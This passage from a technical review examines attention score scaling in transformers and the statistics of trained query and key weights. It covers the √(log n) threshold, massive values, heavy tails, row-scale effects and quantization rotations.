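For uncorrelated token vectors of length √d (q = 1 and p = 0), β_c is √2 and the critical standard deviation is again √(2 log n). If the tokens are more alike, say p = 0.5, β_c rises to 2.

### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Attention at initialization has a defect both below and above β_c. Giorlandino and Goldt describe it using the sum of the squared weights in a row, which is the probability that two tokens drawn at random according to those weights are the same. In very long texts, this probability is 0 below β_c and 1 − β_c/β above it, so at twice β_c it is ½ no matter how much longer the text gets.

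Below β_c, each token receives almost the plain average of all the values, so all tokens get nearly the same output. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank one. Skip connections reduce the problem by adding a layer's input to its output, which preserves the differences between tokens. Above β_c, each token attends mostly to a few others that the random initial weights happen to favour. This is called entropy collapse, because the entropy of a row of attention weights measures how widely the attention is spread. Skip connections don't fix it.

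The practical recommendation is to start below β_c with strong enough skip connections. Giorlandino and Goldt trained a 60-layer transformer on short stories from several starting points, and the runs that began in either collapsed regime failed to learn. Common recipes start well inside the safe range. With GPT-2's σ of 0.02, a width of 768 and normalized token vectors, a GPT-2 small head's scores start with a standard deviation of about 0.31. The critical value is 3.7 at the model's maximum text length of 1,024 tokens.

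The transition is sharp only for infinitely long texts. In finite texts, according to Giorlandino and Goldt, the behaviour starts to change at about β_c/2, or a standard deviation of about 2 for 2,048 uncorrelated tokens. Their theory also assumes that tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. In models that generate text, the theory is an approximation for tokens late in the sequence.

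They also find that below the threshold, the gradients of W_Q and W_K, which training uses to adjust these weights, vanish at initialization as texts get longer. Training can still proceed because the token vectors receive gradients through the skip connections. The first update breaks the symmetric arrangement of tokens that the calculation relies on, so the result no longer applies after that.

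### The spectrum of a random attention matrix

In *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025) reach the same scale by using random matrix theory to study the singular values of the attention matrix. They assume that W_Q and W_K are Gaussian, the token vectors are at right angles to each other, and the text length grows in proportion to the width. When the scores have a constant standard deviation β, well below the critical value, the attention matrix splits into a plain average over all tokens, with one singular value near 1, and a remainder whose singular values are of order 1/√n.

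They prove that the remainder has the same distribution of singular values as a simpler matrix, a result known as Gaussian equivalence. The simpler matrix is the sum of the scores, with variance proportional to β², and independent Gaussian noise, with variance proportional to e^(β²) − 1 − β². At β = 1, the scores account for 58% of the variance. If β grows in proportion to √(log n), e^(β²) becomes a power of n, so the proportions of the mixture change with n. Hayase and colleagues identify √(log n) as the scale at which attention's statistical properties change.

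Part of their proof closely resembles Alman and Song's algorithm. It replaces the exponential function with a polynomial whose degree is proportional to log n / log log n, the same rate that Alman and Song's formula gives when B is constant.

The singular values of the attention matrix do not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, even though the weights are random. An earlier analysis predicted that they would because it treated the matrix's entries as independent. A Marchenko-Pastur test on an attention matrix could therefore wrongly conclude that an untrained model's weights are not random.

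### Random tokens instead of random weights

The √(2 log n) threshold doesn't require random weights. In *Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts* (2026), Yang assumes that the tokens are independent Gaussian vectors of fixed dimension, but the matrix A that determines the scores can be any matrix, learned or not. For a query token x, the scores of the other tokens are independent Gaussian numbers whose standard deviation is the length of Ax, so each row of scores is a Random Energy Model. When this length exceeds about √(2 log n), the row freezes, meaning that a few keys hold a fixed share of the attention.

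At lower strengths, Yang calculates how fast the average output over a text approaches its limit as the text gets longer. The rate depends on H, the largest singular value of A. In the worst case, the expected error falls like n^(−1/2) if H is at most 1 and like n^(−1/(1+H²)) if H is larger. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tokens when H is at most 1, but 32 times as many when H = 2. The rates are sharp, because a simple head with two-dimensional tokens attains them for every H.

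If H grows as fast as √(2 log n), individual outputs stay noisy however long the text is. Averaging them can still remove the noise if different queries pick different keys, which depends on the rank of A. With rank one, every query orders the keys the same way or in reverse, so at very high strength each query picks one of two keys and the average stays noisy. Each additional direction in A whose strength grows in proportion to H divides the squared error of the average by a factor of order √(log n). These limits describe a single layer, and convergence is slow. In simulations with 1,024 tokens and a rank-three matrix at H = √(2 log n), the squared error of individual outputs was 0.43, compared with a limit of 0.32.

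### Scores that are not Gaussian

The √(log n) scale also depends on how the highest scores are spaced. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues ask how large the factor β that multiplies the scores should be in long texts. Among n independent standard Gaussian scores, the gaps between the highest few are of order 1/√(log n), so a factor of order √(log n) is enough to separate them.

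They then consider tokens arranged so that each has a score of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. The gap between these scores, 1 − ρ, stays the same as the text gets longer. For the top score's weight to match the combined weight of the others, e^(β(1−ρ)) must be about n, so β must be about log n/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 and 2,048 tokens, β is about 15. This agrees better with practice, since developers of long-context models such as Qwen multiply the scores by a factor that grows like log n. YaRN, another widely used method, uses a factor that grows like (log n)².

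*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives all these rules from one formula. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores are within t of the highest score in the row. The critical factor is the largest value of log N(t)/t over all positive t. In the fixed arrangement, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = 1 − ρ, which again gives log n/(1 − ρ). For independent Gaussian scores, N(t) grows roughly like e^(t√(2 log n)) near the highest score, which gives a factor of order √(log n). The formula applies regardless of where the scores come from. Hayase and Karakida estimated the power of log n to be between 0.5 and 0.7 in a small GPT model, but between 1.7 and 2.3 in Qwen-7B-Chat.

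## Do the queries and keys of trained models cross the √(log n) line?

Alman and Song's guarantee for their fast attention algorithm holds only if the entries of the queries Q, the keys K and the values V grow more slowly than √(log n), where n is the number of tokens. Aliakbarpour and colleagues plotted histograms of the entries of Q and K in four trained language models, and some entries lay far beyond ±√(log n). In the published version of their paper, they conclude that the assumption "rarely holds in practice". They propose a weaker assumption, that the entries are sub-Gaussian, and build a new algorithm on it.

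The histograms show activations, which depend on the text, and not the fixed weights W_Q and W_K.

### The histograms

The four models are TinyLlama-1.1B, OPT-1.3B, Phi-2 and LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. Each processed the same passage of roughly 500 words about modern research. TinyLlama also processed the letter "h" repeated 2,048 times, which Aliakbarpour and colleagues regard as a worst case. For that input the lines are at ±2.76.

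The plots for the natural passage show all of a model's layers on one horizontal axis from −15 to 15, which makes it hard to follow a single layer or see its tails. For the repeated letter, each of TinyLlama's 22 layers has its own plot. The table gives the outermost axis labels from some of these plots.

| Layer | Values of the entries | Top of the density axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | 8 |
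| 1 | −6 to 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −6 to 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −10 to 4 | 3 |
| 5 | −5 to 15 | 2 |
| 10 | −15 to 5 | 1.25 |
| 15 | −15 to 5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | −15 to 5 | 0.8 |
| 21 | −5 to 15 | 1 |

Aliakbarpour and colleagues describe the entries as more dispersed in layers 0 to 2 and increasingly concentrated from layer 3 onward. Each histogram has a total area of 1, so a taller peak means that more entries lie close together. The peak rises sharply between layers 2 and 3, which fits their description, but the tallest peak is in layer 0, and the peaks mostly get lower after layer 3.

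Over the same layers, the extremes move outward. In layer 0 the axis reaches only ±3, and showing the dashed lines already requires almost that range. From layer 5 onward it reaches 10 to 15 in magnitude, usually on only one side.

The change at layer 3 may be related to the token vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that, in each of several model families, a few huge entries first appear in the vectors of certain tokens at one particular layer. Skip connections then carry these entries to later layers, where the affected vectors hardly change. Nobody has tested whether this happens at layer 3 of TinyLlama on repeated letters.

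A histogram of Q is also less informative when the input is one repeated letter. TinyLlama encodes position only by rotating queries and keys, so identical tokens start with identical vectors. If no start-of-text marker precedes them, the vectors stay identical in every layer, because an average of identical values is the same whatever the attention weights. The 2,048 rows of Q are then identical before rotation, so the histogram's four million entries include only 2,048 different numbers.

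### A narrow bulk with distant extremes

Most entries can move closer to zero while a few move further away. Suppose a head has 64 columns, one for each entry of a query. The entries in 63 of them are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the last column is 10 for every token. The histogram reaches a height of about 1 at its peak, as in TinyLlama's later layers. The last column holds 1.6% of the entries but accounts for 91% of the sum of squares.

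Such a column is nearly invisible in an ordinary histogram. If its values were spread evenly over one unit, they would form a bar less than 2% as high as the peak. A logarithmic vertical axis would make the column clearly visible.

This weakens the claim that the entries are sub-Gaussian, which is based on how the histograms look. Aliakbarpour and colleagues call entries sub-Gaussian if the chance that an entry exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2e^(−t²/σ²) for every t. Every finite matrix satisfies this for some σ, so the size of σ matters. In the example, the 63 ordinary columns need a σ of only 0.57, while the whole matrix needs at least 4.5. The histograms don't show the value of σ for any of the four models.

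### Random numbers cross the line too

For 2,048 tokens, the queries of all heads in one TinyLlama layer form a 2048 × 2048 matrix. If its entries were independent standard Gaussian numbers, about 24,000 of them would lie beyond ±√(log 2048) ≈ ±2.76. Entries beyond this line are therefore no evidence of learned structure.

The number of crossings depends mainly on the scale of the entries, because √(log n), unlike the extreme-value threshold, doesn't include their standard deviation. For example, suppose an untrained layer of width 2,048 has random weights and receives normalized token vectors. If the weights have GPT-2's initial standard deviation of 0.02, the query entries have a standard deviation of 0.91, and about 9,600 of them cross the line. With PyTorch's default initialization, the query entries have a standard deviation of 0.58, and about 7 cross.

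The distance between the extremes and the bulk is more informative. A Gaussian whose density peaks at a height of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the largest of four million samples from it would be about 2. Q has entries of 10 or 15, so its entries can't be independent Gaussians, but the cause could lie in either W_Q or the token vectors.

Large entries matter for Alman and Song's algorithm whatever their origin. A histogram for one text length cannot test an assumption about how entries grow with length. But if entries can be as large as 15, the algorithm has to allow for scores up to 225, and its polynomial must have a degree of about that size. Even degree 4 is impractical for a head with 64 columns.

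### An algorithm for sub-Gaussian entries

Aliakbarpour and colleagues choose a threshold T and look for queries and keys with an entry larger than T. They compute exactly every score that involves such a query or key, and use Alman and Song's polynomial for the rest. If at most n^α entries exceed T, with α below 1, the exact part takes about n^(1+α) time, which is less than n².

Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, the expected number of large entries is at most 2n·d_h·e^(−T²/σ²). The proof uses T = √(c log n) for a constant c, so the bound becomes 2d_h·n^(1 − c/σ²). For a fixed σ, the exponent of n is below 1.

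This choice of T conflicts with another part of the proof as written, which requires T to grow more slowly than √(log n) so that the polynomial part stays almost linear. With that lower threshold, more entries count as large: T²/σ² grows more slowly than log n, and the bound on the number of large entries rises to n^(1−o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero. The bound on the exact part then becomes n^(2−o(1)), which is not below n² by any fixed power.

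A small enough constant c would probably repair the argument, since the exponent of n in the polynomial part would then be only slightly above 1. The saving could still be tiny, because with σ = 4.5, as in the 64-column example, and c below 1, the factor n^(−c/σ²) reduces the bound by less than a third at 2,048 tokens.

The timing experiment does not test the difficult case either. It uses 8,192 tokens and 64 columns of independent Gaussian entries with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest entry is about 0.5, while √(log n) is 3, so the data satisfy the assumption that the method is meant to remove. The method becomes faster than exact attention once the threshold T exceeds 0.26. At that threshold, about 45% of queries and keys contain a large entry, so about 70% of the scores need exact computation. In slides from May 2026, Aliakbarpour and colleagues extend the test to 32,768 tokens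 with thresholds in a similar range.

A separate experiment tests a real model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on five benchmarks. With exact attention, the model averages 75.1%. Applying a degree-6 polynomial to the middle 80% of the attention scores gives the same average, and a degree-4 polynomial gives 72.6%. The largest loss is on the mathematics test GSM8K, where the result falls from 60.6% to 54.8% with degree 4. Applying the polynomial to every attention score gives 0% on all five benchmarks.

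This shows that the most extreme scores need accurate treatment, but not that the sub-Gaussian algorithm works, because the experiment selects the largest and smallest 10% of scores rather than large entries of Q and K. The direct way to find those scores is to compute all of them, which the algorithm is supposed to avoid.

Aliakbarpour and colleagues also propose a version with several thresholds that needs no assumption about the distribution. Its error bound contains the factor e^(B² − 2b²), where B is the size of the largest entry and b is the smallest entry. If B is 10 and b is near zero, this factor is about 10⁴³.

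### Massive values in fixed columns

The large entries of real queries and keys often share a column. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of each column of Q and K, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries over all tokens. The paper calls a column's length a massive value if it exceeds five times the average column length in the same head.

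Random numbers almost never meet this criterion. With 2,048 tokens and independent entries of equal variance, column lengths typically differ from their average by less than 2%. Random Gaussian weights produce columns that meet the criterion slightly more often if the token vectors resemble each other. If all the token vectors are identical, a column's length is proportional to the absolute value of a single Gaussian number, and about one column in 15,000 qualifies.

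Jin and colleagues find massive values from the first layer onward in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and several other models. The values appear at similar positions in different heads. This is much better evidence of learned structure than values that cross √(log n), although it doesn't show what the structure is. The weights in one column of W_Q could be larger overall, or they could line up with a direction that most token vectors share. In Qwen 2.5, a learned bias added to the queries and keys could also be responsible.

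The values V show no such pattern, and neither do the queries and keys of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the affected models use and the others lack. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For queries with 128 entries and the original settings, the fastest pair rotates 57° per token and the slowest about 14° over 2,048 tokens. Massive values cluster in the slow pairs, where the contribution of a large query entry and a large key entry to the score barely changes with the distance between tokens.

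The rotation itself doesn't create massive values, since it leaves the combined length of a pair unchanged. Jin and colleagues see the same pattern before and after the rotation, and infer that the pattern develops during training. The evidence that RoPE causes the pattern is weaker, because the models in the comparison also differ in training data, size and design.

Massive values are a serious problem for the sub-Gaussian algorithm. Its proof assumes that the entries of Q and K are independent, so large entries would be few and scattered. If one column exceeds the threshold for most tokens, the number of large entries grows in proportion to n, nearly every query contains one, and the algorithm has to compute almost all scores exactly.

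Jin and colleagues tested whether massive values affect a model's performance by replacing the largest entry in each head's queries and keys with an average value while the model read its prompt. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 76.9% to 4.0%. It could no longer retrieve a password hidden in a long text, and its accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 95.4% to 11.0%. Its accuracy on questions such as whether a city is in a given country fell less, from 99.4% to 88.2%. Replacing the smallest entries instead had almost no effect.

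Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values mainly help the model interpret the prompt and matter less for recalling facts from training. The contrast is probably less clean than the percentages suggest. Guessing whether a review is positive or negative would score about 50%, so a score of 11% means the model mostly stopped giving usable answers, which is a more general failure than misunderstanding the reviews.

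### Lengths and angles

Other measurements of trained queries and keys look much more like noise. In *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, Lee (2026) studies "key incoherence", the squared length of the longest key in a text divided by the average squared length. It equals 1 if all keys are equally long, and n if all but one are zero. It averages 1.5 across 5,888 heads in 16 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the highest value is 26, in a head of OPT-350m.

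Contrary to what Lee states, the ratio for independent random entries does not approach 1 when the key size is fixed. With 256 tokens and 64 entries per key, independent Gaussian keys give a ratio of about 1.6, because the longest of 256 random keys is noticeably longer than average. Lee also finds a ratio of about 1.5 in randomly initialized models, so key incoherence cannot distinguish trained models from untrained ones.

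It also cannot detect massive values. If one column of K equals 10 for every token, all the keys become longer by a similar amount and the ratio moves closer to 1. Lee compares the rows of K with each other, while Jin and colleagues compare its columns.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, measure the cosine of the angle between queries and keys in 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They leave out the first token, which often receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. In most of the layers and texts they examined, the middle 99.8% of cosines span a range only about 0.6 wide.

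That narrow range is roughly what chance would produce. The cosine of two random directions in 128 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.088, so the corresponding range runs from about −0.27 to 0.27. Small cosines keep the scores moderate even when queries and keys are long. Two vectors of length 20 would have a score of 35 if they pointed the same way, but only 7 with a cosine of 0.2.

In Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, the mean query and the mean key point in more opposed directions than chance would produce. In the four layers for which Chen and colleagues report averages, the cosine between them is between −0.58 and −0.73 in Llama 3.1 and between −0.61 and −0.72 in Ministral 3. Independent random weights would give values near zero, usually within 0.2 for a single head. The cosine in Qwen3 is much closer to zero, between −0.15 and 0.07.

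In Llama and Ministral, then, a typical query points away from the typical key. This lowers the scores of ordinary tokens and leaves more attention for the first token. In one head of Llama 3.2 1B, Lee finds that the first token's score is on average 6.1 above the mean of its row. This arrangement requires W_Q and W_K to be matched to each other, which a histogram of Q or K alone can't show.

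## Do the entries of trained query and key weights look Gaussian?

The most direct evidence about the weights W_Q and W_K themselves comes from an experiment on Llama 3 8B in which Dewage and colleagues counted the attention weights beyond 4σ and set them to zero. They calculated σ separately for each layer's matrix, so differences in scale between layers do not affect the counts.

| Weights, all 32 layers | Entries | Expected beyond 4σ if Gaussian | Observed | Ratio |
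|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 537 million | about 34,000 | 883,337 | 26 |
| Key | 134 million | about 8,500 | 234,239 | 28 |
| Value | 134 million | about 8,500 | 98,866 | 12 |

In Llama 3 8B, about 0.16% of the query weights and 0.17% of the key weights lie beyond 4σ, compared with 0.006% of Gaussian entries and 0.35% of Laplace entries. Chance would typically change the count for the query weights by fewer than 200, which is too little to explain the excess over a Gaussian. The key matrices are smaller than the query matrices because the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head.

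A table in the same paper is captioned as covering entries beyond 4σ in nine models, but it almost certainly counts singular values. It gives only 49,133 for the query weights of Llama 3 8B, or 1,535 for each of the 32 layers, which is the paper's average number of outlying singular values per layer. The other figures match in the same way. If they were counts of entries, the weights would be nearly Gaussian, with slightly fewer large entries in the value matrices than chance would produce. The paper's statement that query and output matrices hold most of the large entries in grouped-query models is also based on this table. Relative to their size, the key matrices have slightly more than the query matrices.

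### Bands of large entries

Model files usually store W_Q and W_K as the transposes of the matrices defined earlier, with one row for each entry of the query or key and one column for each entry of the token vector. Dewage and colleagues use this layout in their maps of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, where the large query weights form horizontal bands. They attribute these bands to particular heads.

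Some columns are also unusually long, more than four standard deviations above the average length. In Llama 2 7B, 33 of the 4,096 columns are this long in the query weights of at least three layers, and 52 are in the key weights. The numbers for Llama 3 8B are 87 and 98. If the matrices were random, the chance of even one column being this long in three layers would be less than one in a million. Column 2533 of Llama 2 7B is unusually long in the query weights of all 32 layers.

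Llama models multiply each entry of the token vector by a learned gain before it reaches the attention weights, so a long column can offset a small gain without the head relying heavily on that entry. Offsetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because a layer's query, key and value weights share the same gains, and column 2533 stands out in the key weights of only 12 layers and the value weights of only one.

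### Histograms that look Gaussian

Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) conclude in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* that similar weights in nine language, vision and multimodal models are Gaussian. Their main statistic is kurtosis, the average fourth power of an entry's distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and is larger for heavier tails. The matrices of LLaMA-7B have an average kurtosis of 3.02.

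However, Si and colleagues discard every entry beyond 3σ before calculating kurtosis. A Gaussian truncated the same way has a kurtosis of 2.83. LLaVA-NeXT has this value, but the other eight models have values between 3.02 and 3.33. The share of discarded entries also suggests heavy tails, at 0.49% in LLaMA-7B compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

Si and colleagues also argue that the entries are i.i.d. They take independence from earlier work and infer a common distribution from the Gaussian shape of the histogram. The histogram can't support the independence assumption, because shuffling the entries would leave it unchanged.

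*Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) likewise describes query weights as Gaussian after pooling all the layers of each model. Its plots show more evenly spread values in SmolLM2 than in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but this may be only a difference in standard deviation. Tails that hold 0.16% of the entries are invisible on an ordinary histogram, so a matrix can look Gaussian and still have 26 times as many large entries as a Gaussian would.

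Separate histograms for each head are more informative. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* compares the weights of every head in 14 models with a Gaussian and finds a close match near the centre in most of them. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, some heads follow the Gaussian curve into the tails. Others have many more weights of large magnitude than a Gaussian would, particularly negative ones. The heads also differ in σ, although they all started with the same value. In this model the histograms generally become narrower with depth, and the largest departures from a Gaussian are in the early layers. The histograms for GPT-2 XL also tend to narrow through the middle layers, but they widen again towards the output.

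The query-key product W_QK departs from a Gaussian more than its factors do. Columns with uneven scales would contribute to this, because each entry of W_QK combines one column of the stored query matrix with one column of the stored key matrix, and the scales of the two columns multiply.

### The middle of the distribution

Counts beyond 4σ concern fewer than two entries in a thousand. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* examines the bulk of the entries instead. For each matrix, it discards the largest and smallest 10% of the magnitudes and fits a Weibull distribution to the rest. In this distribution, the share of magnitudes above t is

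e^(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the scale and k the shape. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line with slope k, which is how the paper estimates it. Laplace entries have k = 1. The magnitudes of Gaussian entries do not follow a Weibull distribution exactly, but the procedure gives k ≈ 1.205 for them, whatever their σ. A smaller k means that the magnitudes are spread more unevenly.

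| Weights | Models | Median k |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian reference | | 1.205 |
| Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately | all 12 | 1.186 to 1.204 |
| Query and key, grouped-query attention | Llama 3, Mistral, three Qwen models | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Query, key and value stored as one matrix | five Pythia models | 1.05 to 1.18 |
| Query and key, a separate key head for each query head | OLMo-1, OLMo-2 | 0.76 to 0.99 |

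Query and key weights therefore differ from a Gaussian even without their largest entries, while feed-forward weights barely do. Key weights are usually further from Gaussian than query weights. Llama 3 8B is an exception, although the share of weights beyond 4σ is slightly larger for its keys than for its queries.

The value of k also varies with depth. In OLMo-1, the query or key weights have k below 1 in layers 7 to 28 of 32. The lowest value is 0.25, for the key weights in layer 2 of OLMo-2. Such values are better read as warnings that the fit may be poor than as measurements of shape. In one comparison, the Weibull distribution fitted best for 62% of 64 query and key matrices of this type and the gamma distribution for 34%, but both failed to reproduce the large number of weights very close to zero.

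The table suggests that sharing key heads limits the departure from a Gaussian. But of the models with separately stored matrices, only two don't share key heads, and those two also differ from the others in training data and other design choices. Training two models that differ only in whether they share key heads would show whether sharing has this effect.

Trimming also hides isolated extremes. The paper measures these in eight models, where the largest weight magnitude in a typical layer is about 7 to 28 times the 99th percentile, compared with a little over 2 times for Gaussian entries. These figures cover whole layers, including the feed-forward weights, so the extremes may not be in W_Q or W_K.

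### Gaussian rows of unequal size

Entries that are Gaussian within every row can still produce a heavy-tailed histogram. Suppose half the rows of a matrix have σ = 0.01 and the other half σ = 0.03. The whole matrix then has

σ = √((0.01² + 0.03²)/2) ≈ 0.022,

which puts the 4σ line at 0.089. For the rows with larger entries, this is only 2.98 of their own standard deviations, and 0.29% of their entries cross it. Almost no entries in the other rows do. Overall, 0.14% of the entries lie beyond 4σ, about 23 times the Gaussian share. The small rows add a sharp peak, 49% higher than that of a Gaussian with the same overall σ.

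Ding (2026), who also developed the Weibull test, finds in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* that real weights behave much like this example. Ding divides every row by its root mean square (the square root of its average squared entry) and fits k again. In the final versions of Pythia models of four sizes, this brings the typical k of the query and key weights to between 1.193 and 1.205. Most of their departure from the Gaussian shape therefore comes from differences in scale between rows.

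The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. The logarithm of a weight's magnitude is the logarithm of its row's scale plus the logarithm of its size relative to the row. If the two parts are independent, their variances add. The logarithm of a Weibull variable has variance π²/(6k²), so

1/k² − 1/k_row² ≈ (6/π²)H² ≈ 0.61H²,

where k_row is the shape after the rows are normalized and H is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the row scales. In small Llama-style models that Ding trained, a formula of this form fits the query and key weights closely, but with a coefficient of 0.79. The higher coefficient is associated with a link between a row's scale and the shape of its distribution, which the calculation assumes away.

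With that coefficient, the values of k in the grouped-query models correspond to an H of about 0.26 to 0.42. Gaussian rows whose scales are log-normal with H = 0.3 would have about 0.15% of their entries beyond 4σ, close to the 0.16% and 0.17% observed in Llama 3 8B. Uneven rows could explain most of the excess in that model. This is only a consistency check, because Ding did not measure Llama 3's rows, and the model's uneven columns must also account for some of the excess.

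The pattern of row scales is learned and is linked to the speeds at which RoPE rotates pairs of query and key entries. Ding trained pairs of models that started from the same weights and saw the same data, but assigned the rotation speeds to different rows. In one pair, the two models' changes in row scale had a correlation of 0.98 when rows were matched by rotation speed, and at most 0.06 when they were matched by position in the matrix. The scales of rows that produce slowly rotating entries tended to grow more. Jin and colleagues also found massive values in the slowly rotating entries of queries and keys.

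The differences appear within the first 800 training steps, when H rises from about 0.03, the level expected by chance in rows of this length, to between 0.10 and 0.13 in every kind of matrix. By step 30,000, H has risen to 0.17 in the query weights and 0.23 in the key weights but fallen in the feed-forward weights. A feed-forward matrix with a Gaussian-looking histogram may therefore have had uneven rows earlier in training.

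The model's predictions also depend on these differences. When Ding evened out the row scales shared by the query and key weights, while keeping each matrix's overall size, the prediction loss rose by 0.14 nats per token. This increase lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 13%.

The Gaussian shape within rows can emerge during training even when the starting weights are not Gaussian. Ding trained models from uniform and Laplace starting weights. With both rows and columns normalized, the magnitudes of the entries approached the Gaussian profile within 10,000 steps and matched it to within 0.3% up to the 99th percentile by step 30,000. A Gaussian histogram therefore does not show that training left the weights unchanged. Ding also cautions that a matching profile does not prove the entries are independent, or Gaussian in the far tails.

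### Random signs

Multiplying a row by a positive number changes none of its signs, so row scales don't affect tests on signs. Sakai and Ichikawa found that the singular values of sign matrices nearly match those of coin flips. They also estimated how many bits per sign a compressor would need if it exploited patterns in the matrix. Their estimate was close to 1, the value for fair coin flips, so they found almost no pattern.

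Their singular-value test would miss some kinds of structure because it measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If five of a block's 512 singular values were far above the random range, the gap would grow by only about 0.01, even though those five directions might be the most important.

Sakai and Ichikawa attribute the random appearance to how rarely weights change sign. A weight can change sign only by passing through zero, and small training updates seldom move a weight of ordinary size that far. They prove that if updates are bounded and weights seldom return to near zero, the probability of at least m sign changes falls geometrically with m. In experiments with models of about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, sign changes were rarer in larger models.

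They also replaced the independent random starting signs with the signs of a random rank-2 matrix, which form a highly regular pattern. They kept the starting weights away from zero and penalized small magnitudes early in training. The pattern largely survived, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only about one point at suitable settings. This supports the view that the signs of ordinary trained weights look random because they started that way.

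Weights may keep their initial signs less often in some models. The Weibull paper reports that the feed-forward and attention-output weights of five Pythia models correlated only weakly with their initial values after training. If the initial and trained weights are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.2, about 44% of the signs differ, close to the 50% expected if the signs were independent.

### The largest weight and random rotation

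Large weights are a problem for quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few levels. Four bits allow 16 levels. If the levels evenly span the range of a matrix whose largest entry is 5.5σ, as in a 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix, they are 0.73σ apart. If the largest entry is 42σ, they are 5.6σ apart, and nearly every weight is rounded to one of the two levels closest to zero.

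*QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) calls a matrix μ-incoherent if no entry is larger than μ times the root mean square of all the entries. For a matrix with mean zero, the smallest such μ is the largest entry in units of σ, which is the quantity that the extreme-value threshold applies to. This μ is at least 1, and equals 1 only when all entries have the same magnitude. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) proves that the squared error of simple rounding is at most proportional to μ²/(2^b − 1)², where b is the number of bits. Keeping the same guarantee when μ doubles therefore takes about one more bit per weight.

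Chee and colleagues reduce μ by multiplying the weight matrix W on the left and right by random orthogonal matrices U and Vᵀ, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. The network then multiplies its input by V, by W̃ = UWVᵀ, and by Uᵀ, in that order. Without rounding, this gives the same result as multiplying by W.

*QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) uses faster rotations built from random sign changes and Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude. If a 4096 × 4096 matrix has a single nonzero entry, its μ is 4,096, and the rotation reduces μ to 1 by spreading that entry evenly over the whole matrix. In a typical matrix, each rotated entry is a sum of many original entries with random signs, so it is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The largest entry should then be near √(2 log N)σ, or about 5.5σ for a matrix of this size.

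The proven bound for weights is much weaker. Tseng and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the μ of a rotated m × n matrix is at most 2 log(4mn/δ). For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 45. Their bound of order √(log n) applies to a different matrix, which contains the eigenvectors of the layer's input statistics.

Low-rank matrices show why the guarantee for weights is weaker. If W = xyᵀ, each entry of the rotated matrix is the product of an entry of Ux and an entry of Vy. Both vectors look roughly Gaussian, and the largest of the 4,096 entries in each is about 3.8 standard deviations. The largest entry of the rotated matrix is then about 15 standard deviations, so a matrix of very low rank can fail a test on its largest entry even after rotation.

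Rotation makes trained weights more even. Chee and colleagues plotted the largest weight in every layer of OPT-2.7B before and after rotation, and found that rotation generally reduced it. *SDQ-LLM* (2025) shows the effect on one query matrix, from layer 3 of OPT-1.3B. Before rotation, some columns have much larger average magnitudes than others, and a Hadamard rotation smooths out the differences. Gadhikar and colleagues choose the rotation that minimizes the sum of the fourth powers of the weights, which gives a lower μ than random Hadamard rotations.

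*QTIP* (2024) describes the entries of a rotated matrix as approximately independent Gaussian numbers. This approximation is useful for designing a quantizer, but a bound on the largest entry does not imply that the entries are independent. Rotation leaves every singular value unchanged and can be reversed to restore the original weights exactly, so a rotated W_Q can have an almost perfectly Gaussian histogram and still retain all the structure learned in training.

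## How do singular values reveal structure that single entries hide?

A test on singular values can find structure in a matrix even when a histogram of its entries looks Gaussian. The test compares the singular values with the range that pure noise would produce, which random matrix theory predicts very precisely for large matrices.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at least n, and fill it with i.i.d. entries of mean zero and standard deviation σ. It has n singular values. When m and n are large, nearly all of them lie between the edges s₋ = σ(√m − √n) and s₊ = σ(√m + √n), and their histogram follows the density

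p(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πnσ²s).

This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967 and written here for the singular values rather than their squares. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the histogram is a quarter circle with edges at 0 and 128σ.

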